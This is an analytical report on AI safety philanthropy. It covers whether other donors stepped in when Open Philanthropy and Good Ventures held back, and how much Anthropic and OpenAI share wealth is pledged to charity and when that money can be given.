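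FAR.AI had reasons to want other funders anyway. It expected a mix of funders to protect its independence and help it survive if one withdrew. It also planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and support over 20 fellows a year. A large grant from Coefficient Giving could pay for part of that growth and still leave work for Schmidt Sciences or Tallinn to fund.

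## Did other funders give more when and where Open Philanthropy held back?

Other funders gave more in 2026, when Coefficient Giving was expanding quickly, than in 2024, when Open Philanthropy was slow to spend. If they had mainly been making up for Open Philanthropy's restraint, they should have given more in 2024. They did replace some of the money that particular groups lost when Good Ventures narrowed its giving that year, but slowly and unevenly, and one of the largest replacement gifts came from Dustin Moskovitz himself.

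### Giving in 2025 and 2026

The fullest set of figures comes from Manifund's bulletin of November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2026 figure covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 2026 figure is a target |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 figure is an upper limit for all causes |
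| Astralis | no figure | $100m | 2026 figure is a plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 2026 includes $29m from Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | includes money from Moskovitz and other listed funders |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Manifund's database has only $25m for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2026 figure is an outside estimate |
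| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Coefficient Giving is one of its funders |
| Beckers's foundation | no figure | about $10m | a multi-year pledge, averaged |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | includes some of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | one fund closed and another replaced it |
| **All except Coefficient Giving** | **$157m** | **$852m** | |
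| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** | |

The recorded figures show Coefficient Giving's share of funding falling even though its giving more than doubled, because all other funders together gave more than five times as much as before. But $416m of the others' $695m increase comes from five funders whose 2025 figure is missing or zero. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for an estimated $250m of that, and by November it had not published a list of the grants behind the estimate. Astralis and Beckers's foundation did give money in 2025, so part of their apparent growth comes from missing data.

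The seven other funders with figures for both years increased their giving from $157m to $436m. Coefficient Giving's share of the total given by it and those seven fell only from 72 to 70 per cent. If the $29m that Moskovitz gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund is counted with Coefficient Giving's money instead of the other funders', the share stays at 72 per cent. On that basis, Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving together gave about 2.5 times as much as the year before, and the other seven gave about 2.6 times as much.

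Even this may overstate the other funders' share. If Longview misses its $200m target and only doubles its giving, to $120m, Coefficient Giving's share will have risen to 76 per cent. The $1bn figure for Coefficient Giving is less of a problem than it looks, because by September the organisation expected to spend more than that on AI safety alone.

So the fall from 72 to 54 per cent mostly reflects new names on the list. Some of those names may well be new donors, and the OpenAI Foundation certainly brings new money. But funders who were already giving in 2025 don't seem to have increased their giving relative to Coefficient Giving's.

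### The slow year

Open Philanthropy committed $168m to AI safety in 2024 and $351m in 2025. If its slowness quickly drew in other donors, they would probably have given unusually large amounts in 2024 and less in 2025.

Two funders fit this pattern. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33m in 2023, $41m in 2024 and $35m in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund gave around $5m to $6m a year through 2024, but only $1.2m in 2025. Both have other explanations, though. Jaan Tallinn's five-year pledge ended in 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers partly attributed its later closure to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy.

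Longview, by contrast, more than doubled its giving in 2025. If it gave $60m that year, it gave under $30m in 2024. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave roughly $7m between its launch in September 2023 and the end of 2024, and about $15m in 2025. Together these four funders gave at most about $84m in 2024 and about $111m in 2025. Their combined giving grew by roughly a third while Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving doubled.

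Open Philanthropy's share of the money was smaller in 2024 than in 2025, but only because its own total was low. A smaller share doesn't by itself show that other funders gave more, because a funder that holds back loses share even if nobody else gives an extra dollar.

A delayed response is harder to rule out. A donor who noticed the gaps of 2024 might have needed a year or two to find advisers and set up a fund, so the money would have arrived in 2025 or 2026. Astralis, which started in about 2024, would fit that timing, but so would a donor who became worried about AI in 2024 and had never heard of Open Philanthropy. With one very large funder and three years of usable figures, the totals aren't enough to distinguish a delayed response from independent interest.

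### What else was changing

AI improved quickly throughout this period, and that alone could have led all funders to give more. Coefficient Giving and the seven smaller funders grew similarly, as one would expect if they were all responding to that progress.

Some of the new funders had little reason to base their giving on what Open Philanthropy left unfunded. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) describes a fund that ten foundations launched in October 2025 with a commitment of $500m over five years. Its first grants, made in May 2026, included $3m for a project on "AI Civics" with the Digital Public Library of America. Open Philanthropy worried mainly about catastrophes, so more money from it would have done little to meet the need for such a project.

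The new funders also included companies. In September 2026 Mercor promised $5m for safety research. In October the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power, which it valued at $250m over five years, to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves both commitments out of its table. Neither looks like a response to a shortage of grants from Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy also began recruiting donors in earnest in 2024, just as Good Ventures neared its intended rate of spending. Berger thought the recruiting had "a surprising degree of early success". Growth in other people's giving after that could be due to either the recruiting or Good Ventures' restraint.

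Comparing different kinds of work over the same years avoids some of these problems. News about AI should have helped groups whether or not Good Ventures supported them. If funding gaps attract donors, the groups that Good Ventures dropped should have gained more funding from other donors than similar groups that it kept.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, add no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. If Open Philanthropy directed roughly $670m that year, the withdrawal removed at most about $34m a year, some of it from animal welfare. Good Ventures said that it, not Open Philanthropy, made the decision.

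Good Ventures said it was leaving because of limited attention rather than limited money. It had added new areas so quickly that its leaders no longer had time to engage with each one. It accepted that it was "very likely" leaving good opportunities unfunded, and hoped other donors would fund some of them and make the fields more resilient. It did not say it was leaving to attract those donors, but it clearly saw their arrival as a possible benefit.

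Good Ventures published no list of what it had dropped, so grantees and other funders had to piece one together. In and around AI safety, it included:

- the "rationality community", a network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worried about AI early on
- research on "digital minds", meaning whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral concern
- many right-leaning American think tanks
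- outreach to high-school students.

In comments on Berger's forum post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz wrote that almost every area the foundation supported took some of his energy, which he found hard to justify where he lacked conviction. He rejected "PR risk" as too narrow a description and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as tighter limits than money. He thought digital minds deserved moral concern but wanted another funder to take on the work, which he believed would not cost much at that stage. Of the rationality community he wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it did more good than harm.

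Good Ventures did not drop these groups for lack of money, so its withdrawal is a useful test. But it is far from a clean one, because work that seemed odd or politically awkward to Moskovitz may have seemed so to other rich donors too. If those donors stayed away, that would not show that they ignore gaps in more conventional work.

### Benjamin Todd's estimates

Benjamin Todd, who evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, made the best early estimate of the harm to groups in categories that Good Ventures did not fund. He guessed that these groups had recently had access to only about 25 per cent of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He also estimated that their funding bar in the round he had just worked on was 1.5 to 3 times as high as the bar for other groups.

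Todd was well placed to make the comparison, since he had spent the round looking at what each applicant could do with more money. But he published no calculation for either figure, and he was speaking for himself, not the fund. He put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic funding at over half. If the true share was about 75 per cent, his 25 per cent is what remained. If it was closer to half, other funders must have been refusing these groups too.

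The estimate of the bar is more revealing. On Todd's figures, another dollar for the excluded groups would have done 1.5 to 3 times as much good as the last dollar given to ordinary safety groups. That difference would have disappeared if other donors had fully replaced Good Ventures. The fund had given out over $19m, more than the planned $5m to $15m, and Todd still saw many gaps. But only a few months had passed since the announcement, and he expected other donors to cover the worst gaps within a couple of years.

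One reader of his post wrote that it had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate quickly. This is very direct evidence of crowding in, because the reader learned of a gap and acted on it. But the reader was already a donor and held the shares, and may only have given sooner.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records $4.5m over two years, from 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* records another $2.96m over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and some exploratory projects. So Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from parts of Lightcone's work a year before Good Ventures'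 announcement, and its average support had already fallen from $2.25m to $1.48m a year.

Other donors then replaced the money, though only just. Lightcone raised a little over $2m of the $3m it sought in its main appeal for 2025. Later grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund let it make a deferred $1m interest payment. By the end of the year, donations had covered the $3.1m it spent beyond its own revenue.

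In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure had less than a month's money in the bank. It needed about $2m to continue as before and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4m. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1.46m raised.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund helped less than its published figures suggest. Of the $1.3m it recommended for Lightcone in 2025, $500,000 was a matching pledge. Tallinn had also advanced money for Lightcone's settlement with FTX and was recovering part of it by paying only half of what the fund recommended. Many of the fund's evaluators are friends of Lightcone's staff and cannot vote on grants to Lightcone.

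That left private individuals to supply most of the rest, and many of them used LessWrong and wanted to help pay for it. One full-time alignment researcher gave Lightcone their entire budget that year for donations to reduce existential risk. Without Lightcone's fundraising appeal, that money would probably have gone to another safety group. Such gifts kept Lightcone open but added little to total funding for AI safety.

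### MIRI

MIRI has done much better, but it is a confusing example. Todd listed it among the groups that Good Ventures no longer funded, but the large grants seem to have stopped well before 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's support at about $14.8m between 2016 and 2020, though the site marks that entry as unverifiable. The page also lists a 2021 gift of about $15m in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

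If those figures are roughly right, a single new gift was as large as all of Open Philanthropy's grants combined and came soon after the last of them. But Buterin may simply have had far more to give, because 2021 was a boom year for cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) notes that donors who hold cryptocurrency have tended to give a lot in boom years.

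At the end of 2024, MIRI still had just over two years of reserves and postponed a planned fundraiser (MIRI 2024). A year later it launched its first fundraiser since 2019, with a goal of $6m (MIRI 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6m.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10.0m | 61% |
| Anonymous donor, January 2026 | $2.9m | 18% |
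| About 350 individual donors | $1.8m | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund match | $1.6m | 10% |

The appeal itself therefore raised $3.4m, a little over half its goal. The individual donors included 195 who had not given to MIRI before. They gave about $0.7m, which was 38 per cent of the individual donations but only 4 per cent of the $16.3m in the table. They may not have been new to AI safety, and a bestselling book by two of MIRI's leaders had made MIRI much better known in 2025.

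The $10m from Moskovitz is the most surprising part, because he had said that he no longer wanted responsibility for the rationality community and then became by far the largest donor to MIRI, one of its oldest organisations. More than half of the $16m therefore came from the couple whose foundation, Good Ventures, had stayed away, though someone who saw only MIRI's accounts might conclude that the foundation's absence had attracted all of it from elsewhere.

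The anonymous $2.9m donation is better evidence that a funding gap attracts money. The donor approached MIRI after its appeal fell short and gave the remaining amount. MIRI would otherwise have spent much of 2026 raising funds. If the donor had seen the goal met in December, they might have given less or given to another cause. How they would otherwise have used the money is unknown.

### Digital minds and the smaller categories

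For digital minds, other funders took almost a year to organise a joint response. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a respondent from the research group Rethink Priorities thought the group had lost significant money for this work. It had raised some elsewhere, but had no long-term commitments. In May 2025, Longview, Macroscopic and Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund launched the Digital Sentience Consortium, which offered research fellowships, money for people changing careers, and project grants, according to *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025).

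The three funders moved into an area that Good Ventures had left, but none was new to philanthropy. Macroscopic had its own interest in the welfare of AI systems. Longview hosted the consortium, and Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $16m for its general costs seven months earlier. Although Good Ventures would not fund research on digital minds, its money helped fund Longview, which found other funders for that research.

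Interest in the subject was also rising for other reasons. The May announcement noted that Anthropic had devoted 22 of the 123 pages in its Claude 4 report to whether the models might deserve moral concern. Some of the consortium's money would probably have come even if Good Ventures had stayed.

Good Ventures partly reversed its decision after about 16 months. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that by October 2025 Good Ventures would again consider recommendations on digital minds. By then it would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups. Berger did not think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy could already take such proposals to other donors.

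Longview stayed in the field after Good Ventures returned. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited a second round of applications, with a deadline in July, and *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) describes more specific technical research than the year before. If Longview's donors had only wanted to fill a gap, they would have had less reason to continue. But without funding totals for the years before and after 2024, it isn't clear whether the field ended up with more money or less.

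Funding for right-leaning groups is even harder to trace. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3.7m, about 11 per cent of that year's round, for the Foundation for American Innovation, Lightcone and MIRI, three prominent groups outside Good Ventures' remit. That is a meaningful sum for the groups, but Tallinn did not make his fund a replacement for Good Ventures.

People in the thread also disagreed about how firmly Open Philanthropy had excluded the right. Habryka thought it was very reluctant to fund anything that looked right-wing in American politics. Another commenter pointed to earlier grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and to the American Conservative Union for a criminal justice project. Those grants were for other causes and predated the withdrawal, so they are weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy approached AI policy funding after 2024.

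No obvious replacement funder emerged for high-school outreach. The head of Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers, said in the thread that Leaf was short of money, partly because of the new policy, and reported knowing of no funder who had stepped in. The EA Infrastructure Fund was willing to make grants in the area but was much smaller than Open Philanthropy.

The clearest case of one funder taking over from another is in animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had supplied 80 to 90 per cent of the Shrimp Welfare Project's money, under a grant due to end in 2025. The Navigation Fund agreed to cover the gap through 2026, and also committed money to the Wild Animal Initiative and to Rethink Priorities' work on insects. A new foundation formed to support some scientists who studied insect welfare, but at the end of 2024 it had not yet replaced all the funding they had lost.

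In these cases, money came mostly where a wealthy donor already cared about the work. McCaleb's foundation could replace a grant for shrimp within months. But the $20m a year it once announced for AI safety seems never to have appeared, although Todd was pointing to many funding gaps there. Leaf also had a funding gap, but it had no wealthy donor who already cared about its work.

### Moskovitz and Habryka on what attracts donors

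Moskovitz thought other donors were scarce because the wider movement around his giving had become less and less appealing to them as it took on more fringe causes, not because Good Ventures paid for too much. If so, narrowing the movement's scope might bring in donors who had kept their distance. When FTX's founders began giving on a large scale, he felt that more funders were on their way. He wrote that after FTX collapsed, "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true.

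Habryka argued nearly the reverse in the same discussion. He thought the unusual work that Good Ventures was dropping had drawn in Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. In his view, LessWrong, MIRI and speculative research on the long-term future had convinced such people that these problems mattered, and fewer donors like them would come if that work shrank. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and suspected that a different approach could have built a much larger coalition.

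Later events don't settle the argument. Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb all gave to Lightcone or supported it publicly, which suggests that they valued that kind of work, but all three were involved before 2024. Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation came later, and would probably be uncomfortable with much of what Good Ventures dropped. That fits Moskovitz's view, but it also fits almost any other account of why they came.

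Habryka's other complaint, which is easier to assess, concerns Lightspeed Grants, a programme he had worked on that was meant to let donors other than Tallinn use a method like the S-process. He asked Open Philanthropy to pay for the programme's development and running costs, but not its grants. By his account, Open Philanthropy's staff declined, discouraged him from the work over several years, and then ended funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He largely stopped working on Lightspeed.

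Habryka conceded that Open Philanthropy could reasonably have left this to Tallinn, and another commenter made the same point. Moskovitz said he was sorry if its staff had dissuaded him. Still, restraint probably delayed other people's giving in this case. If Open Philanthropy had paid for a few engineers in 2023, something like Lightcone Commons might have existed two or three years earlier, though far fewer people had large sums to give then.

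### Nuclear security after MacArthur

Nuclear weapons policy, another small field, went through something similar when the MacArthur Foundation, long one of its main private funders, decided in 2021 to leave. This was a much larger change for that field than Good Ventures' withdrawal was for AI safety, because MacArthur stopped funding the whole subject.

Longview Philanthropy was among the funders that moved into nuclear work, with help from Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant for that work. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that by the end of 2025 it had a private nuclear fund and four nuclear grantmakers, compared with six for AI. But Longview does not publish how much it directs to nuclear work, so we can't tell from its larger staff whether the field recovered the money it had lost.

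When MacArthur, the main funder of nuclear security, left the field, the gap was not enough to bring in Open Philanthropy, the obvious successor, which was far richer and cared about global catastrophes. Nuclear security was not one of Open Philanthropy's official causes, which Todd attributed to the belief that money for AI did more good on average.

The timing makes this case harder to interpret too. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, less than a year after MacArthur's decision became public, and the war gave donors a new reason to worry about nuclear weapons. But nuclear policy had no equivalent of the AI boom. Its experts did not have friends and former colleagues whose shares were suddenly worth millions, so a group that lost its main funder had fewer rich people to ask for money.

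## How much wealth from AI company shares is pledged to charity, and when can it be given?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980m shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3bn and valued the company at about $1.5tn. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and closed the third at $87.64.

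The company, its employees and its founders have promised much of this wealth to charity, about $250bn at the offer price. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8bn to all its causes since 2014, so even a small part of the new money could greatly increase AI safety funding. But almost none of the promised money has reached a charity yet, and nearly half consists of pledges the founders are free to withdraw.

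### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic committed 846.8m shares, or 5 per cent of its total, to the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74bn at $87.64 each. That percentage is based on the shares that existed on 30 June, counting stock options and similar rights as if their owners had used them. At $83 a share, a $1.5tn valuation implies about 18bn shares, so the fund now holds closer to 4.7 per cent.

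Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company's board can, but need not, add another 2 per cent of the shares to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 per cent from a set baseline. The news site TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, which would put the first such point at $124.50 a share. At that price, the fund's existing shares would be worth about $105bn, and the extra 2 per cent would add over $40bn.

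Anthropic has given these shares to a fund it owns, which is a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a 501(c)(3) charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Unlike an ordinary US private foundation, the LLC does not have to pay out roughly 5 per cent of its assets each year. A 5 per cent payout on $74bn would be about $3.7bn, twice what Manifund expects all the AI safety funders on its list to give in 2026. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for distributing the money, but it has promised to explain the fund's governance in the coming months.

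Anthropic says the fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to "specific populations", such as workers who lose out because of AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. It mentioned AI safety research mainly as something it does inside the company, because that research has commercial value as well as a public benefit. That doesn't exclude grants to outside safety groups, but those groups couldn't budget for one based on the announcement.

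### Employees' pledges and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares to charity through a programme in which the company adds shares of its own. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. A longer-serving employee who pledges 10,000 shares therefore secures 40,000 for charity. At $87.64 a share, those are worth $3.5m, of which the employee supplies less than $0.9m.

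TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23bn and that Anthropic would add about $53bn in matching donations, at a share price of around $95. The estimate for the match is better supported. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, traces the estimate to Anthropic's stock market filing, where the company reported reserving more than 550m shares for pledges made before 30 September. At $95, those shares are worth just over $52bn, close to TechCrunch's figure.

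The $23bn for employees' own shares seems to have been calculated from that reserve, and it depends on how many pledges qualify for the three-to-one match. Employees would have pledged only about $18bn if all of them did, and $53bn, as much as the company, if none did. TechCrunch's figures work out to an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two thirds of the pledged shares would qualify for three to one. That is plausible, since the people who joined early usually have the most stock.

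Anthropic has 5,300 employees. If half of them made all the pledges, the average participant has pledged about $8m at $87.64 a share and will direct about $26m once the company adds its contribution. The typical pledge must be much smaller than the average, and some pledges may come from people who have since left. Still, hundreds of employees could have more to give than many of the donors Longview and Open Philanthropy spent years looking for.

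Anthropic pays its match in non-voting Class N shares, but the lack of a vote shouldn't make them harder for a charity to use. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing in the United States, Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary shares and generally convert into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider.

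Other shareholders bear the cost, because each share that Anthropic adds leaves them owning slightly less of the company. The figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a non-cash expense. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg treats this expense as the first glimpse of the money about to reach nonprofits. Anthropic would find it awkward to back out after reserving shares and telling investors about the cost, but employees still have to hand over the shares they pledged.

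### The $156bn estimate

TechCrunch added the fund, the employees' pledges and the match together and got $156bn. It left out the founders' pledges. All the money is in Anthropic stock, so the total changes with the share price:

| | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (23 November) | At $95 (TechCrunch's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $74bn | $80bn |
| Employees' pledges | $20bn | $21bn | $23bn |
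| Company match | $46bn | $49bn | $53bn |
| **Total in the estimate** | **$136bn** | **$144bn** | **$156bn** |
| Founders' pledges (not in the estimate) | $112bn | $118bn | $128bn |

A one-dollar change in the share price changes the total value of the pledges by about $1.6bn, which is comparable to the total Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. By the same calculation, the pledges were worth $183bn at the first trade on 19 November and almost $40bn less at the close on 23 November. A charity that hires staff based on a pledged number of shares therefore depends heavily on one company's share price.

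The total covers about 1.6bn shares, far more than the 980m that Anthropic sold in its record offering. If charities and donors all sold these shares at once, they would probably push the price down, so they will have to sell gradually.

Canelakes finds that the $144bn is nearly a quarter of the $617bn that Americans gave to charity in 2025, according to TechCrunch. That comparison makes the new money look a little larger than it is, because it sets a stock of wealth against a yearly flow. Spread evenly over ten years, $144bn is about $14bn a year, or just over 2 per cent of American giving. Even a twentieth of that, about $700m a year, would still be a very large amount for a field as small as AI safety.

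Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in a May 2026 blog post that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37bn a year in intended philanthropy. Pollard (2026) reports the estimate in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Intended giving may not all happen, and this caveat matters most for the founders.

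### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. The pledged shares were worth $112bn at the offer price, which implies that the seven together own about $140bn of Anthropic, or $20bn each on average.

In the filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders haven't decided the size, timing or recipients of individual gifts. One early gift will apparently be unrelated to AI safety. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

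These pledges also make up a large part of the most quoted figure about Anthropic's generosity. The company says roughly 20 per cent of its stock is dedicated to the "public good", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders' 80 per cent comes to about 8 per cent of the company. The fund adds 5 per cent, and the employees' pledges and the match together add a little under 5 per cent. The total is nearly 18 per cent, almost half of which is revocable.

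Rich founders have a mixed record of keeping charitable pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects people who made their money in AI to be in more of a hurry to give, because they see great danger and great promise in the technology.

Anthropic's founders also lack one common reason for holding on to stock, which is fear of losing control. They jointly own a company that holds a special Class F share. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, but no right to profits. The founders' voting power therefore seems not to depend on how many ordinary shares they keep. (A separate trust elects a majority of the board, so the founders don't control everything.)

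Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can vote some shares that now belong to charities. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the documents attached to the IPO filing, under which two charitable shareholders give him their votes. The founders may therefore give up little power when they donate shares, even though they give up a great deal of money.

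### When the shares can move

Shareholders in a newly listed company usually agree not to sell for some months, so that they don't flood the market. These agreements, known as lock-ups, are the main reason so little of the pledged money has been given.

Most holders of Anthropic stock face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end around 17 May 2027. It could end earlier, after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results. The lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, so many employees can't donate most of their shares before spring 2027. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, or until shortly after the third-quarter 2027 results, but they can release some of their shares after about 180 days.

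Charities can't tell from a lock-up date when they will receive money, because many employees will probably give first to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account run by a sponsor. The donor gives shares to the fund and gets the tax deduction immediately. The sponsor usually sells the shares and invests the proceeds, and the donor can recommend grants at any time. No law requires the account to pay out anything in a given year.

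The tax rules encourage people to contribute to such accounts early. A deduction is worth most in a year of high income, which for many Anthropic employees will be the year they first sell stock. An employee who wants to support AI safety but hasn't worked out which groups are good can move shares into an account in 2027, claim the deduction, and postpone choosing recipients for years. The donor can't take the gift back, but research groups receive none of the money until the donor decides where it should go.

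Anthropic works with Daffy, one of the companies that offer these accounts. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects young people who work in AI to give faster than earlier generations of donors did. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the view is plausible. Someone who thinks AI could become dangerous within a few years has much less reason to wait than someone who wants to endow a museum.

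For now, the money being given comes from Anthropic's corporate budget. In November 2026 the company pledged $50m to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for nonprofits in the Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and the community organisation GLIDE. Anthropic had previously committed $200m to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150m to a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. It also gave $40m during 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This was political spending rather than charity, and it is the only one of the four that clearly serves AI safety.

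### The OpenAI Foundation

A nonprofit already owns OpenAI's charitable wealth, which puts it in a quite different legal position. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it put the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about 26 per cent of the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave OpenAI's latest valuation in June as $730bn, which would make that stake worth about $190bn. The real figure may be somewhat lower, since shares issued to new investors dilute the foundation's holding. Even so, the stake is probably worth more than the Anthropic fund, the employees' pledges and the company match combined.

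No founder can revoke this money. But almost all of it is in OpenAI stock, and in June OpenAI was still preparing to go public. The foundation can't spend shares directly, so it has to sell them or find cash in some other way.

The foundation has three main programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, "AI resilience", and support for civil society and philanthropy. It is developing a fourth on the economic effects of AI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience programme, which covers defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only some of this work is the kind of AI safety that Open Philanthropy funded.

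In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130m in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Outsiders therefore cannot check Manifund's estimate of $250m for 2026, or tell how much of it goes to causes such as vaccine stockpiles and alignment research. If the estimate is right, the foundation is giving away about 0.13 per cent of the value of its stake that year.

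A shortage of staff explains at least part of this. In August the foundation described its resilience team as "still small", and Manifund could find only three publicly named members, one of whom leads the biological work. In November the foundation was still advertising for a programme officer to handle grants on model safety, and safety groups had no way to apply for funding. Open Philanthropy was also short of staff in 2024.

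### Early investors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit. Even 0.1% of Anthropic would be worth about $1.5bn, so this holding alone could pay for a lot of AI safety work.

If the nonprofit does fund such work, it may appear in lists of funders under an unfamiliar name, but the money would still be the same couple's. Anyone counting new donors would have to leave it out, along with the $29m that Moskovitz gave through Jaan Tallinn's fund and the $10m he gave to MIRI.

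Coefficient Giving has gone further in separating itself from AI profits. It sometimes invests in companies that work on AI or biosecurity, and it expects to make several more such investments over the coming years. In October 2026 it explained that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps the shares. They go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so any gains will pay for bed nets rather than more AI safety grants. The arrangement is meant to prevent accusations that Coefficient Giving funds AI policy work to protect its own holdings. The Against Malaria Foundation reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

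Tallinn's Anthropic shares also give him more to donate, but his interest in AI safety is much older than they are.

### What the donors owe to Open Philanthropy

The fortunes have nothing to do with how much Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety. Anthropic would have grown as it did if Open Philanthropy had spent twice or half as much in 2024. In May 2026 investors put $65bn into Anthropic, valuing it at $900bn before their investment. By the time it listed six months later, it was worth about $1.5tn. By a rough calculation, the shares that the founders have pledged gained $35bn in that time, more than four times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes in its history.

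The wish to give the money away also seems to predate any gap that Open Philanthropy left. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described a car ride with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, in which they discussed the idea of "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". Both finished their doctorates before Open Philanthropy launched in 2014. One anecdote told many years later doesn't prove much about anyone's motives, but it makes it hard to argue that these two took up philanthropy because a large foundation was holding back.

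Open Philanthropy may also have mattered to Anthropic's founders through personal ties. When it gave OpenAI $30m in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers, and that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Two of the seven founders therefore knew the largest funder of AI safety very well before they had any fortune to give away, though it is unclear who influenced whom.

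Open Philanthropy probably influences employees' giving through institutions. Faisal names GiveWell and Longview among the likely recipients of their donations, along with AI safety and global health groups. Open Philanthropy has close ties to GiveWell and Longview. An employee with $5m to give and no time to study the field can now call an adviser, get a list of vetted projects and have the money donated within months. Much of this support for donors exists because Open Philanthropy funded it.

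A donor moved by Open Philanthropy's restraint would say they gave because good safety work was going unfunded. None of Anthropic's founders seems to have said this publicly. When the company announced its fund, it described a gap concerning workers who lose their jobs, where it thought "bolder approaches may be needed", but didn't mention Open Philanthropy or any safety group short of money. Employees have said very little publicly about why they pledged, and a three-to-one match is a strong reason in itself.

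The clearest statement by an owner of AI company shares still comes from the reader of Benjamin Todd's post who sold extra OpenAI stock. There may be many more such people at Anthropic, and they would have had no particular reason to announce it.

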